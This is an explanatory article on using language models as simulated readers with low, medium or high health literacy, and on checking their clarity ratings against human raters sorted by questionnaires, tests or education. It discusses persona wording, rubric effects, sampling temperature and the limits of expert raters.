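# Using language models to simulate readers of different health literacy, and checking their ratings against people

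## Health literacy and the idea of a simulated reader

A simulated reader is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that a researcher has instructed to respond to a text as a certain kind of person would. In health communication, the researcher usually specifies whether that person has low, medium or high health literacy, and asks for a rating. The researcher shows the model a leaflet, a hospital discharge summary or a correction of a false claim about vaccines, and asks how clear such a reader would find it. Researchers use these ratings instead of panels of real readers, which cost more and take longer to assemble. How useful the ratings are depends on how closely they match those of real people.

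### Health literacy, its kinds and its levels

Health literacy is a person's ability to find, understand, judge and use health information. Nutbeam and Lloyd (2021) point out in *Understanding and Responding to Health Literacy as a Social Determinant of Health* that definitions differ in emphasis, but almost all share those four elements. The World Health Organization's 1998 definition, reproduced in the Nordic Welfare Centre's *Health literacy concept and definition*, includes motivation as well as skill and covers much more than reading pamphlets and making appointments.

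Many adults have limited health literacy. In 2011 the European Health Literacy Survey interviewed about 1,000 people in each of eight countries and sorted them into four levels (insufficient, problematic, sufficient and excellent). *Health literacy in Europe* reports that 12% were in the lowest level and 47% in the lowest two, which together count as "limited" health literacy. The proportion with limited health literacy ranged from 29% to 62% across countries, and was higher among older people and people with little money or schooling. It was higher still in Latvia, where fewer than one respondent in four reached the upper two levels in a 2026 survey reported by FREE Policy Briefs, a series of policy papers.

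In 2000 the public health researcher Don Nutbeam divided health literacy into three kinds. Functional health literacy is the basic skill a person needs to get health information and act on it for a set purpose. A man with high blood pressure uses it when he reads on the packet that he should take one tablet each morning, and does so. Interactive health literacy lets him draw meaning from several sources and apply it when circumstances change. Suppose the tablets make him dizzy: he looks up the side effects, describes his own to the pharmacist and settles with her what to do next. Critical health literacy is the ability to analyse information and use it to gain more control over one's life. He needs it to weigh a newspaper's claim about salt against his own risk, or to work out that his night shifts may have something to do with his blood pressure and take the matter to his union. (Nutbeam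 and Lloyd do count collective action of that sort as part of the critical kind.)

A researcher describing a reader to a language model wants a shorter description. Song, Anik and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking at the Right Level*, built a system that writes corrections of Covid-19 misinformation for different audiences. They turned Nutbeam's three kinds of health literacy directly into levels: functional became low, interactive became medium, and critical became high. *Health literacy and public health*, a systematic review of definitions and models, gives this ranking some support, because it presents the three kinds as steps that support progressively greater independence in health decisions.

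Still, the translation loses a good deal. Nutbeam and Lloyd stress that literacy depends on content and context, so someone with strong skills may struggle in an unfamiliar hospital or with a doctor they find intimidating. A level fixed to the person cannot represent this, or the many people who manage one task but not another. Pelikan, Straßmayr and colleagues (2022), in *Executive Summary of the International Report on the Methodology, Results, and Recommendations*, describe a later European survey of 42,445 adults in 17 countries, conducted from 2019 to 2021. On average, 8% said that acting on advice from a doctor or pharmacist was difficult, while 42% said the same of judging the advantages and disadvantages of different treatments. About a third of adults, then, had difficulty with the second task but not the first.

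The labels can also shift in meaning. In Nutbeam's scheme, functional health literacy means having enough skill for everyday tasks. But Song and colleagues tell their model that the low-literacy reader may struggle with medication labels and appointment slips, so this reader partly lacks functional health literacy. Researchers also tend not to measure the upper two kinds. *Generic Health Literacy Measurements for Adults*, a review of the available questionnaires and tests, found that most of those built on Nutbeam's model examine only functional health literacy.

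This may matter less than it sounds for a leaflet about taking tablets, because reading one draws mostly on functional skill. It matters more for a correction of misinformation, where the reader has to decide whom to believe.

### What a readability formula can and cannot tell

Writers could easily estimate the difficulty of a text long before language models existed. In the early 1940s Rudolf Flesch developed the formula now called Flesch Reading Ease, which needs only the number of words, sentences and syllables.

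Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

A higher score means an easier text. In *How to Write Plain English*, Flesch gives the example "John has a profound affection for Mary." It has 7 words and 11 syllables, so the average sentence length is 7 words and the average word length is about 1.57 syllables. The score is 206.835 − 7.105 − 132.943, or about 67. In Flesch's samples, comics averaged 92, *Reader's Digest* 65, the *Harvard Law Review* 32 and a standard car insurance policy 10. Flesch set 60 as the minimum for plain English, and *Online platform vs. doctors*, a study of patient information on childhood cataracts, gives the same figure as the usual threshold for patient education.

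These features are worth counting because a longer sentence makes the reader hold more in mind before settling on its meaning, and a word with several prefixes and suffixes takes more work than a short one. The formula works as a warning to writers that a draft has become too dense.

The formula cannot show whether a given reader understands a text, because it uses no information about the reader. A text gets the same score for a nurse as for a frightened patient who left school at fifteen. The formula also ignores meaning, so the seven words about John and Mary still score 67 when put in random order. "The lump is benign" has 4 words and 5 syllables and scores 97, easier than the average comic. Yet research summarized in *Effect of a Clear Communication Training on Medical Residents' Use of Jargon* shows that patients often misunderstand words such as "benign" and "fracture", even when they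 say they know them. *Tip 6. Use Caution With Readability Formulas for Quality Reports*, a guidance page from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, notes more generally that formulas do not measure whether the words are familiar to the intended readers, and that two formulas may place the same text several school grades apart.

Song and colleagues nevertheless use Flesch's score as a stand-in for the functional side of health literacy, because a computer can calculate it for any number of texts. They assign scores of 80 to 100 to low health literacy, 60 to 79 to medium and 0 to 59 to high. The last band includes the car insurance policy, which would therefore count as suitable for people with high health literacy, although they would presumably dislike reading it too. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not measure whether readers find a text helpful, trustworthy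 or respectful, and they add a simulated reader to judge these qualities.

### From automatic judge to simulated reader

An LLM learns from a very large amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next, and further training teaches it to follow written instructions. The user gives it a prompt containing instructions and any material to work on, and the model replies with text. Unlike Flesch's formula, the model responds to word order, meaning, and whether a difficult term is followed by an explanation.

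Researchers use LLMs to score text in place of human raters, a practice they call LLM-as-judge. The prompt contains the text, the quality to score and a rubric that defines each point on the scale. A program records the model's score and then submits the next text. Song and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in this way to check their corrections for accuracy. Their prompt described the model as an expert fact-checker and instructed it to return a 1 if the correction was factually correct and a 0 if it contained false or misleading claims.

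Persona prompting adds a description of a person for the model to imitate. To get a rating from a reader with low health literacy, Song and colleagues told the model to assume it was one, added the detail about medication labels and appointment slips, and asked it to score from 1 to 5 how clear the correction was and how well it dealt with the false claim. For medium and high health literacy, they used the same model but changed the description and some of the rubric's wording.

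A prompt can assign a model the role of a fact-checker or of a simulated reader, but the two roles differ in what makes an answer correct. Whether a fact-checker's verdict is correct depends on whether the medical claims are true, regardless of who is reading. When a simulated reader with low health literacy gives a text a 2, the score is correct only if people with low health literacy would give it about a 2. Medical knowledge cannot establish how those people would rate the text. It may even make the simulated ratings less accurate, because the model has been trained on many medical texts and retains that knowledge when a prompt describes someone who has not read them.

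### Rating, answering and conversing

Researchers also use simulated readers for tasks other than rating texts. They have the model answer questions about a text as the described person would, for example when the patient should come back to the clinic. They also have it play a patient in conversation, often to test a chatbot before real patients use it. Conversations need a different kind of check, because the model has to ask what patients ask and misunderstand what patients misunderstand over several turns.

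Rating and answering are closer to each other, but a rating records perceived clarity (how easy the reader says the text is), while answers to questions record tested comprehension (what the reader gets right). Among real people, the two differ considerably. *Patient's Information Needs and Understanding When Reading Anatomic Pathology Reports*, a study of people reading laboratory reports on tissue samples, found that participants gave an accurate meaning for only 48% of the terms they were confident of knowing. For another 37% they gave no meaning, so not all of the shortfall is error. One report contained the phrase "Resection margins negative for cancer", which means that the pathologist found no cancer at the edges of the tissue the surgeon removed. A confident reader took it to mean that the tumour was not cancerous.

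A simulated reader that reproduced people's ratings perfectly could therefore reproduce their overconfidence too. A hospital that used it would find out how clear patients think a text is, which is useful, but not how much they learn from it.

The model's answers to questions about a text remain useful as evidence about its ratings. Suppose a model in the role of a reader with low health literacy rates a discharge summary as very hard to follow, then answers every question about it correctly. The rating may match people's ratings, but it is very unlikely to have come from difficulty understanding the text, so there is less reason to trust the model's rating of the next one.

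### Why researchers want a substitute

İlgen and Hattab (2025), in *Toward Human-Centered Readability Evaluation*, cite a 2022 controlled experiment in which simplified health texts raised correct recall from 33% to 59%, with the largest gains among participants who had less education or limited English. To know which version of a text works for such readers, a writer ought to ask them, but this is difficult to do.

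The first obstacle to using human raters is cost, which is the reason Song and colleagues give for simulating readers. A panel of people would also be too slow. The system learns by trial and error. It drafts four corrections for each false claim, receives a score for each draft and adjusts itself towards the better ones. With 352 claims in the training set and three passes through them, a training run needs more than 4,000 ratings, and the system needs the ratings for each set of drafts before it can make its next adjustment.

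Recruitment may be the hardest part, because the readers whose opinions matter most are the hardest for studies to reach. *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases* drew on 215 volunteers, of whom 65% had at least a bachelor's degree and only three had left high school without a diploma. Official surveys with far more resources have a similar problem. IPTK, a Malaysian government health research institute, surveyed 9,758 adults in 2023 with a written questionnaire, so its staff first had to check that each person could read and write. The resulting estimate of 27% with limited health literacy leaves out the people with the greatest difficulty.

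Researchers can simulate readers with low health literacy at any time and in any number. This is useful because people in this group are the hardest to recruit, but the same difficulty makes it risky, because researchers are least able to check the model against them. İlgen and Hattab, of Germany's public health institute, accept that large-scale human feedback can be impractical to collect, but warn that systems trained on feedback from other AI systems may drift away from what people need.

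Answering that worry requires checking, text by text, whether the scores from a simulated reader at each level of health literacy match the scores that people at that level give. Plausible ratings are not enough, because a model could give a text full of Latin terms a low score based only on a stereotype of readers with low health literacy.

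## Writing the prompt: the reader, the scale and the form of the answer

A simulated reader consists of a page or less of instructions. The researcher chooses how to describe the reader, what to ask, how to word the scale and what form the answer should take, and any of these choices can change the scores. If the low-literacy reader gives a leaflet a 2 and the high-literacy reader gives it a 4, the researcher will want to know which choice produced the gap. Some ways of writing the prompts make that impossible to find out.

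### Describing the reader

The shortest persona prompts give a literacy label and a few typical difficulties. Song and colleagues, for example, describe a low-literacy reader who has trouble with medication labels and appointment slips, a medium-literacy reader who copes with straightforward information but may struggle with "complex or abstract concepts", and a high-literacy reader who can analyse, combine and apply complex information. The model has to infer the rest, including how a person who has trouble with an appointment slip would interpret a paragraph on vaccine trials.

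A second approach describes the reader by education and other demographics. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, had four models answer questions as people of a given education, gender, age, ethnicity and frequency of visits to the doctor and the emergency room. These categories combine into 192 personas, none of which specifies health literacy. Survey panels record such demographics, so researchers can look for real people who fit each description. But education is a loose guide to how well someone reads a medical document. The low-education group in this study includes everyone without a college degree, which could include a hospital porter with thirty years on the wards. The prompt doesn't specify how low education affects reading, so the model's answers may reflect a stereotype.

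The third kind of description spells out behaviour. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *DischargeBench*, test how well one model explains a discharge plan to another model that plays the patient. Their patient with low health literacy cannot reliably interpret prescription labels, misreads dosing intervals, nods to hide confusion and depends on family to explain things. Their patient with high health literacy notices when two drugs have overlapping side effects. Education is a separate trait. The patient who finished high school follows "twice daily" but may miss "with food", and the college graduate may skim details that seem familiar. The researchers can therefore create a college graduate with low health literacy, a combination that a purely demographic prompt has no way to express. (They also vary personality and how well the patient remembers past illnesses.)

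Details about how a reader behaves give the model more to act on, but some suit a conversation better than a rating. For example, if the prompt describes a patient who nods to hide confusion, the model could rate a leaflet as unclear because the patient is confused, or as clear because the patient hides it. Before using such a description, the researcher has to decide whether the rating should record what the reader thinks or what the reader would admit.

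Two emergency physicians talked with 48 of the simulated patients. On each criterion, they agreed in at least 91% of their ratings that the portrayal fitted its description. This shows that the simulated patients match what doctors expect of people with low health literacy, but doctors may misjudge such people, particularly those who nod without understanding.

Personas based on test scores depend less on anyone's expectations. Panda (2026), in *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation*, simulated people with low, medium and high chart-reading skill. The low group corresponds to roughly the bottom 16% of people who took a standard chart-reading test, and Panda based its description on published findings about the errors such readers make. Health communication researchers could do the same with a health literacy questionnaire, and would then know which real people to compare with each persona.

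The prompt may also need to vary how firmly the reader holds a false belief, either instead of literacy or alongside it. *Speaking at the Right Level* quotes a Reddit user who refuses mammograms because "it is the squishing that causes cancer". Someone who firmly believes that will probably judge a correction differently from someone who has just heard it, even if both read equally well. *Ask or Answer* (2026), a study of conversations about health misinformation, therefore describes its simulated users by commitment to the false belief as well as by health literacy. Song and colleagues do not include commitment.

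### How much the wording of the persona matters

Two researchers with the same reader in mind may describe that reader differently in the prompt. Panda expects "difficulty reading charts", "limited experience with data visualization" and "a third-grade reading level" to produce different answers, although a researcher might mean the same thing by all three.

Experiments on other kinds of persona give some idea of how much the wording matters. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) compared nine ways of describing the same person's race and gender to five models. They told the model "You are a Hispanic woman", asked it to think of one, or gave it an interview in which the person had already stated who she was. They also varied whether a name, a plain description or a labelled category conveyed race and gender. On survey questions, the wording made a modest difference.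 For the best model, the average distance between simulated and real answers was between 0.12 and 0.14 for all nine wordings, compared with 0.25 for random answers. The wording mattered far more in free text, where one model wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions of Hispanic people in a language other than English when asked to think of such a person, and none when the same description came as an interview. Ratings on a scale resemble survey answers more than free text, so the wording may make only a modest difference to them too.

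*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), a study of personal advice in 12 languages, changed only the clause that made the persona a native speaker. The main differences kept their direction, but their size and statistical significance varied with the wording. If health literacy personas behave the same way, a finding that low-literacy readers rate a text lower than high-literacy readers is more likely to hold when the prompt is reworded than a finding that they rate it 1.2 points lower. The size matters when ratings are compared with a cutoff. Song and colleagues discard any background document that the simulated reader rates below 3, so a shift of half a point could change which documents their system uses.

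None of these experiments varied a description of health literacy, and there is no agreed method for finding the best one. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), which simulates answers to a survey of values, acknowledges the lack of consensus and uses one fixed template so that others can repeat the work. However, using a single template doesn't show whether another sensible wording would have given a different result.

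A simple remedy is to write three or four paraphrases of each persona, run them all and report the spread in ratings. If the ratings differ as much between paraphrases of the low-literacy reader as they do between the low- and high-literacy readers, the researcher should not report a difference between levels. It is best to write the paraphrases before seeing any human ratings, to avoid the temptation to keep whichever one matches them.

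### What the scale rewards

Song and colleagues ask all three simulated readers the same question, about clarity and success in correcting the false claim, but give each reader a different rubric. The rubrics are condensed below.

| Score | Low-literacy rubric | Medium-literacy rubric | High-literacy rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very hard to understand; does little to correct the claim | Too complex or ambiguous; fails to correct the claim | Oversimplified or incomplete; lacks depth |
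| 3 | Generally clear; corrects the claim fairly well | Generally clear, though slightly complex in parts | Generally clear and adequate, though some complexity may be missing |
| 5 | Extremely clear and very easy; corrects the claim completely | Extremely clear and easy; corrects the claim fully | Extremely clear, insightful, nuanced and well supported |

A correction might read, in full, "The vaccine cannot give you Covid, because there is no live virus in it." It deserves a 4 or a 5 under the low-literacy rubric, but a 1 or a 2 under the high-literacy rubric because it is short and offers no evidence. A model that ignored the persona and applied only the rubric would still produce this difference.

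The rubrics also let each reader report only one kind of problem. The high-literacy reader has no score that specifically describes a text as too dense, and the low-literacy reader has none for a condescending text.

This makes one of the paper's results hard to interpret. Song and colleagues also had each simulated reader rate corrections written for the other literacy levels, and reported the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. For corrections that a model wrote from instructions alone, the low-literacy reader's average rating was 0.75 for low-literacy texts and 0.55 for high-literacy texts. The high-literacy reader's averages were 0.68 for low-literacy texts and 0.75 for high-literacy texts. The researchers conclude that readers generally prefer texts at their own level. They may be right, but given the rubrics, we would expect the same pattern from a model that wasn't simulating a reader.

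Separate rubrics can be reasonable. People with high health literacy may well find a very simple text thin, and the paper cites earlier research that supports this. If the aim is to train a system to write detailed corrections for them, it makes sense to reward detail. But the scores are not good evidence of what readers want, because the researchers wrote that preference into the rubric. Using human raters does not automatically solve this problem. Song and colleagues gave theirs the same guidelines as the model, and people told to mark a text down for oversimplification will tend to do so.

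Each score also mixes clarity with success in correcting the claim. In the low-literacy rubric, a 2 can mean that the text leaves the reader confused or that it corrects the claim only partly. A writer whose draft gets a 2 does not know whether to shorten the sentences or add evidence. A draft that is clear but never addresses the claim fits none of the five descriptions.

All three prompts also tell the model that the correction was "written for your understanding". Real readers of a leaflet seldom get this assurance, and it may make the model's ratings more lenient or stricter. The statement is also false when a reader rates a text meant for another level, and the paper gives no alternative wording for that case.

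Using the same questions for every reader would be better. The first could be about clarity alone, rated from 1 ("I could follow almost none of this") to 5 ("I could follow all of it the first time"). The second could be about how well the text answers the false claim, and the third about whether it gives too little detail, too much or about the right amount. High-literacy readers could still say that a text gives too little detail, but so could everyone else, so a difference between their answers would have to come from the persona.

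### Crossing every reader with every rubric

A researcher who already has separate rubrics can measure how much they affect the ratings by combining every persona with every rubric. For example, the same model could rate 50 simply written corrections in twelve conditions: three personas and a prompt with no persona, each with the low, medium and high rubric. Nothing else should change between conditions, and the prompts should omit the sentence about whom the text was written for. The scores below are invented to show the calculation.

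| Reader described in the prompt | Low rubric | Medium rubric | High rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low literacy | 4.3 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Medium literacy | 4.3 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| High literacy | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| No persona | 4.2 | 4.0 | 2.7 |

*Invented average scores for 50 simply written corrections, on a scale from 1 to 5.*

A study that gives each reader only the matching rubric would produce three of these twelve numbers: 4.3, 4.0 and 2.6. It would report that low-literacy readers like simple corrections 1.7 points more than high-literacy readers do.

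The other cells show how the 1.7-point difference divides between the rubric and the persona. Changing only the rubric for the low-literacy reader lowers the score by 1.4, from 4.3 to 2.9, and then changing the reader lowers it by another 0.3, to 2.6. In the opposite order, changing the reader lowers the score by 0.2 and changing the rubric lowers it by 1.5. On average, the rubric accounts for 1.45 points and the persona for 0.25, so about 85% of the apparent difference between readers comes from the rubric. With no persona (the bottom row), switching from the low to the high rubric also lowers the score by 1.5.

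If the two orders give very different answers, the effect of the persona depends on the rubric, and the researcher should report the separate cells instead of an average. A person who struggles with appointment slips is unlikely to mark a text down for missing nuance, and it is hard to predict how a model will respond to a prompt that combines that persona with that rubric. A fourth rubric that suits every reader is a useful check. A persona effect of 0.25 means little if two runs of the same condition give averages 0.2 apart.

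Simple texts also give a low-literacy reader little difficulty, so the researcher should repeat the test with dense ones. Suppose that, under the low rubric and with no persona, the average rating falls from 4.2 on simple texts to 3.1 on dense texts. If the averages with the low-literacy persona are 3.7 and 2.6, the persona has only made the model rate both kinds of text half a point lower. If they are 4.2 and 2.1, the persona has made the model more sensitive to difficulty, which is what the researcher wanted. The researcher would still need ratings from real readers with low health literacy to know whether they are that sensitive.

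Panda comes close to testing one column of this table. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, rated how attractive several charts were on a seven-point scale, answering the same questions with low, medium and high personas and with no persona. For one chart, the averages were 4.40, 3.99 and 3.78 for the three personas and 4.00 for no persona. For another, they were 4.95, 5.00 and 4.62, with 4.54 for no persona. With the scale held constant, the low and high personas therefore differed by about 0.6 points on the first chart and 0.3 on the second. People gave these charts average ratings of 3.02 and 3.82, well below every simulated reader's, and for the second chart all three personas were further from the human average than the prompt with no persona. The ratings measured attractiveness rather than clarity, and the human averages cover people of all skill levels, but the result suggests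 that personas alone may have rather little effect.

### Collecting the answer

The simplest instruction, used by Song and colleagues, is to return only a whole number from 1 to 5. The answer is easy to process, but it doesn't show how close the model came to giving a different number.

Before a model answers, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Suppose the probabilities are 0.2 for a rating of 2, 0.5 for a 3 and 0.3 for a 4. A setting called temperature controls how the program running the model chooses among them. At temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they add to 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities don't change, and the model answers 3 half the time. At 0.5, it answers 3 about two-thirds of the time. At 0, by convention, it always gives the most likely answer.

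A temperature of 0 makes the scores easy to reproduce, and Jang and colleagues chose it for the model that grades their conversations. For simulated readers, researchers more often want to see how much the answers vary. Ma and colleagues asked each persona each question ten times at a temperature of 1, and Panda also took ten answers, at 0.7. Ten answers is a small sample, since an answer that the model gives 10% of the time will be missing from about 35% of such samples (0.9 to the tenth power).

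Some models let the researcher read the probabilities directly, which avoids the repetition. In the example above, the average score, weighted by probability, is 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.3 = 3.1, while the single most likely score is 3. Over many texts, this small difference separates drafts that would otherwise tie. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, found that scores based on the whole distribution usually outperform the single most likely score when models judge the quality of text. They also found that the best range for the scale varied by model and dataset, so there is no general reason to prefer ten points to five. The simplest choice is the scale the human raters will use.

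*Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) gives a further reason for keeping the distribution: people disagree with each other, and a single score discards that disagreement. But ten answers from one persona show only how much the model's answers vary for one description, and that need not resemble the disagreement among the many real people who fit it. Some models' answers hardly ever vary. Lutz and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, put more than 99.9% of its probability on one answer in 88% of cases. If asked the same question ten times, such a model will nearly always give the same answer, which a careless researcher could mistake for agreement among readers.

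The researcher also has to decide how the model can respond when the reader would not know the answer. A person with a confusing leaflet may not know when to take the tablets, and a format that accepts only definite answers forces a guess. Ma and colleagues included "I don't know" and "Not provided" among the options for some questions, but required the models to return a single letter with no explanation. The models chose these options less often than people did, and the researchers suspect that the format was part of the reason.

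A prompt that allows the answer "I don't know" needs careful wording. When Jang and colleagues test what their simulated patient has learned, they tell it to answer "I don't know" if the conversation did not cover the topic. This is sensible for measuring what the other model explained, but it does not explicitly allow for a patient who heard the explanation and did not understand it, which is the case that matters most for low health literacy. A better instruction would mention both cases, and the human raters should have the same options. Multiple-choice tests raise a similar problem, because a reader who has understood nothing can still guess. *DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the forerunner of *DischargeBench*, gives its simulated patients a ten-question multiple-choice exam.

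Finally, the model can explain its rating before giving it. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) uses a grading prompt that requires a brief analysis before the score and three to five exact quotations from the text as evidence. It averages three separate attempts. Quotations would also help when simulating a reader. If the model gives a leaflet a 2 and quotes "take on an empty stomach" as the obstacle, the researcher can ask real readers about that phrase.

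However, an explanation may make the model a better reader than the person it is imitating. While explaining a sentence about "renal impairment", the model may work out that the term means poor kidney function, then rate the leaflet as if the reader had known. Explanation also reduces the spread of scores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that models often become more certain of one score after reasoning, and that leaving the reasoning out often improves their judgments. Those models were judging quality themselves, not simulating patients. For simulated patients, Ma and colleagues found that the effect depended on the model and the kind of question. Their reasoning instruction also asked how "this person" would interpret the summary, which moved the model from playing the patient to describing one, so either the reasoning or the change of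 perspective could have affected the answers.

For now, researchers have to test both versions to choose between them. They can run each on a few dozen texts that people have already rated and keep the version whose ratings are closer to the human ones, as long as they leave those texts out of the final comparison.

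## Finding human raters at each literacy level

To check a simulated reader, a researcher needs ratings from real people and a sound way to sort them by health literacy. If the low-literacy group includes capable readers who underrated themselves on a questionnaire, a model that matches their ratings is simulating more capable readers than intended.

### Asking people about their abilities or testing them

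Researchers measure health literacy either by asking people how well they handle health information or by setting them a task and marking the answers. *Generic Health Literacy Measurements for Adults* found eleven general instruments that rely on self-report and eight that test performance.

The Newest Vital Sign is a performance test that takes about five minutes. An interviewer shows the person an ice cream nutrition label and asks questions such as how many calories the whole container holds and whether the ice cream would be safe for someone allergic to penicillin, peanuts, latex gloves and bee stings. *Health Literacy among Non-Familial Caregivers of Older Adults*, an Italian study that used the test, gives the usual reading of the scores: 0 or 1 means that limited health literacy is very likely, 2 or 3 that it is possible, and 4 to 6 that health literacy is adequate.

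The test shows whether someone can find facts in a short document and do simple arithmetic with them, but it reveals little about whether they can weigh up a rumour about vaccines. Self-report questionnaires cover a wider range of skills. In the long questionnaire from the European Health Literacy Survey, people rate how easy or difficult they find tasks such as getting information about symptoms that worry them. But they are giving opinions of their own ability, and some want to make a good impression. Tests largely avoid that problem, although they can feel like school exams and leave people ashamed, as Moriishi, Takano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Examining the Factor Structure of Objective Health Literacy and Numeracy Scales*.

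Performance tests and self-report questionnaires often sort people differently. Moriishi and colleagues gave five performance tests and the European questionnaire to 16,097 adults in Japan. The tests measured how well people knew medical words, handled numbers, and combined information to reach a judgement. These three abilities correlated fairly strongly with one another (0.53 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match) but weakly with self-reported health literacy (0.14 to 0.24). *Associations of Objective Functional and Subjective Health Literacy with Reproductive Health Knowledge* (Karácsony, Völgyiné Bujdosó and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.115 between the Newest Vital Sign, a performance test, and a four-item questionnaire among 346 pregnant women in Hungary. The questionnaire put 16.5% of the women in the lowest category, compared with 1.7% for the test.

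Part of the explanation is probably that people judge themselves poorly, but *Health literacy, exercise self-efficacy, and physical activity in university students* (2026) cautions that the instruments also differ in subject matter and breadth. Someone may correctly report that they find it hard to choose between treatments and still have no trouble with an ice cream label.

A researcher should therefore choose the instrument that fits the persona. If the prompt describes someone who struggles with medication labels, a test fits better, because the prompt describes what the person can do. However, the ratings being compared are of perceived clarity, which a reader's confidence may well affect. Ideally, the researcher would use both instruments and report the results for each. People who score high on one and low on the other should be a separate group, since confident poor readers are among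 the patients a hospital most needs to know about.

### The Brief Health Literacy Scale for Adults

Song and colleagues used a self-report questionnaire, the Brief Health Literacy Scale for Adults, to place their six raters at literacy levels. Rasmussen, Aaby and colleagues (*The Brief Health Literacy Scale for Adults*, 2023) adapted it from a questionnaire for schoolchildren. It has ten statements, two on each of five topics: theoretical knowledge, practical knowledge, critical thinking, self-awareness and citizenship. One statement is about whether the respondent can follow advice from health professionals, and another is about whether they can judge if health information is right or wrong. The respondent answers each statement with "not at all true" (1 point), "not completely true" (2), "somewhat true" (3) or "absolutely true" (4), so the total ranges from 10 to 40.

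| Total score | Health literacy level | Share of 300 Danish adults |
|---|---|---|
| 10–25 | Low | 6% |
| 26–35 | Moderate | 69% |
| 36–40 | High | 25% |

Suppose a man who left school early takes pride in looking after his health. He answers "absolutely true" to six statements and "somewhat true" to the other four, so he scores 6 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 36 points, which puts him in the high group. On the Newest Vital Sign, he gets one of the six questions right. A pharmacy assistant who is aware of how much she doesn't know answers "somewhat true" to five statements and "not completely true" to five. Her 25 points put her in the low group, although she gets all six test questions right.

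The researcher would then compare the low-literacy persona with the pharmacy assistant and the high-literacy persona with the man who left school early. If the man says that a dense leaflet baffles him, the high-literacy group will look less able than the low-literacy group. If he is as confident about the leaflet as he is about his own ability, he'll give it a 5, and the researcher will conclude that people with high health literacy find it perfectly clear.

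*Characteristics of personal health information management groups* compared three groups of respondents to a survey on Mechanical Turk, an online work platform. Among the 152 people with usable answers, the group that rated its own general literacy highest scored lowest on a health literacy test.

The scale is also too imprecise to place individuals with much confidence. Its reliability in the Danish sample was 0.80, where 1 would mean no random error. Rasmussen and colleagues treat 0.7 as enough for comparing groups but 0.85 as the minimum for assessing individuals, which is what choosing a rater requires. Scores in the sample had a standard deviation of about 4.2, so the typical error in one person's score is roughly 4.2 × √(1 − 0.80), or 1.9 points. Someone who scores 26 could easily have scored 24 on an equivalent set of statements and been placed in the low group.

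The boundaries between levels come from the children's version, and Rasmussen and colleagues say these boundaries still need testing in adults. Until then, a researcher could recruit only people who score at least a few points from any boundary, and also give them the Newest Vital Sign.

### Education as a shortcut

Education is easier to record than health literacy, and Ma and colleagues used it to describe their personas when they compared models with 99 people. But education and health literacy were only loosely related in two samples.

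In the Danish sample, people whose education ended with primary school averaged 30.6 on the Brief Health Literacy Scale, those who had finished high school 32.3, and those with a master's degree 33.6. The primary school and master's averages differ by only three points, while scores within each group had a standard deviation of about four. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the primary school group would outscore one from the master's group about three times in ten.

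Karácsony and colleagues found that 51% of women with higher education rated their health literacy as adequate, compared with 40% of women with secondary education. Education made practically no difference to scores on the Newest Vital Sign. The study may understate the usual relationship between education and test scores, because 72% of the women were graduates and 84% of the whole sample reached the test's top category, which left little variation for education to explain.

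Education is still useful for recruitment, since seeking out people with little schooling will probably find more people with low health literacy than advertising to everybody. But each volunteer then needs a test, since some will have high health literacy.

### Why experts cannot stand in for patients

Researchers can also avoid the recruitment problem by asking doctors or nurses which texts patients would find clear. They are easier to find, and they meet patients every day, but they already know what the words mean.

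*Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (Bert, Rosset and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in Turin. In one, 341 adults recruited through social media read an invented discharge letter for a patient with chronic lung disease, in either a conventional version or a simpler one written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model. They then answered questions worth up to 5 points. With the conventional letter, the median score was 3 for people with a healthcare background and 1 for everyone else. With the simpler letter, the medians were 4 and 3.5, a difference that could be due to chance. Medical knowledge helped more with the harder letter, so professionals are least likely to notice the difficulty in the texts that most need rewriting.

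In the other study, 791 medical and nursing students gave both versions of the letter a median of 3 out of 5 for how clearly it dealt with doubts and concerns, although the full spread of their ratings favoured the simpler version. The general public gave the conventional letter a 2 and the simpler letter a 4. The comparison is rough because the students read longer letters, but it suggests that trained readers may barely notice an improvement that is obvious to patients.

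Experts can also err in the opposite direction. In *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026), people without medical training rated simplified answers about diabetes 4.78 out of 5 on average for ease of understanding, while people with medical training rated them 3.50. The researchers suggest that trained readers found the answers too thin. The evidence is weak because there were only ten raters, and the overall average of 4.76 fits the two group averages only if nearly all the ratings came from the untrained group. Still, if experts are too generous to difficult texts and too harsh on simple ones, a researcher can't correct their ratings by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

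Experts and patients do sometimes agree. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Preoperative Patient Education in Superior Capsular Reconstruction*, asked three surgeons and five patients to assess three leaflets about a shoulder operation, each written by a different model. The leaflet that the surgeons scored highest for understandability was also the one that the patients rated highest. With only three leaflets, that could easily be a coincidence. The surgeons agreed with one another more than the patients did, but this makes experts look like better raters than they are, because three people with the same training may agree closely and all be wrong about what a patient can follow.

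It is also unsafe to let healthcare professionals decide which patients belong in the low-literacy group, because there is very little evidence that their impressions are reliable. *The Agreement between Patients' and Healthcare Professionals' Assessment of Patients' Health Literacy* (Voigt-Barbarowicz and Brütt, 2020) reports a search of 6,762 records that found only seven studies comparing professionals' estimates with patients' measured health literacy. Professionals are more useful for checking that a text is accurate and complete, which patients usually can't do.

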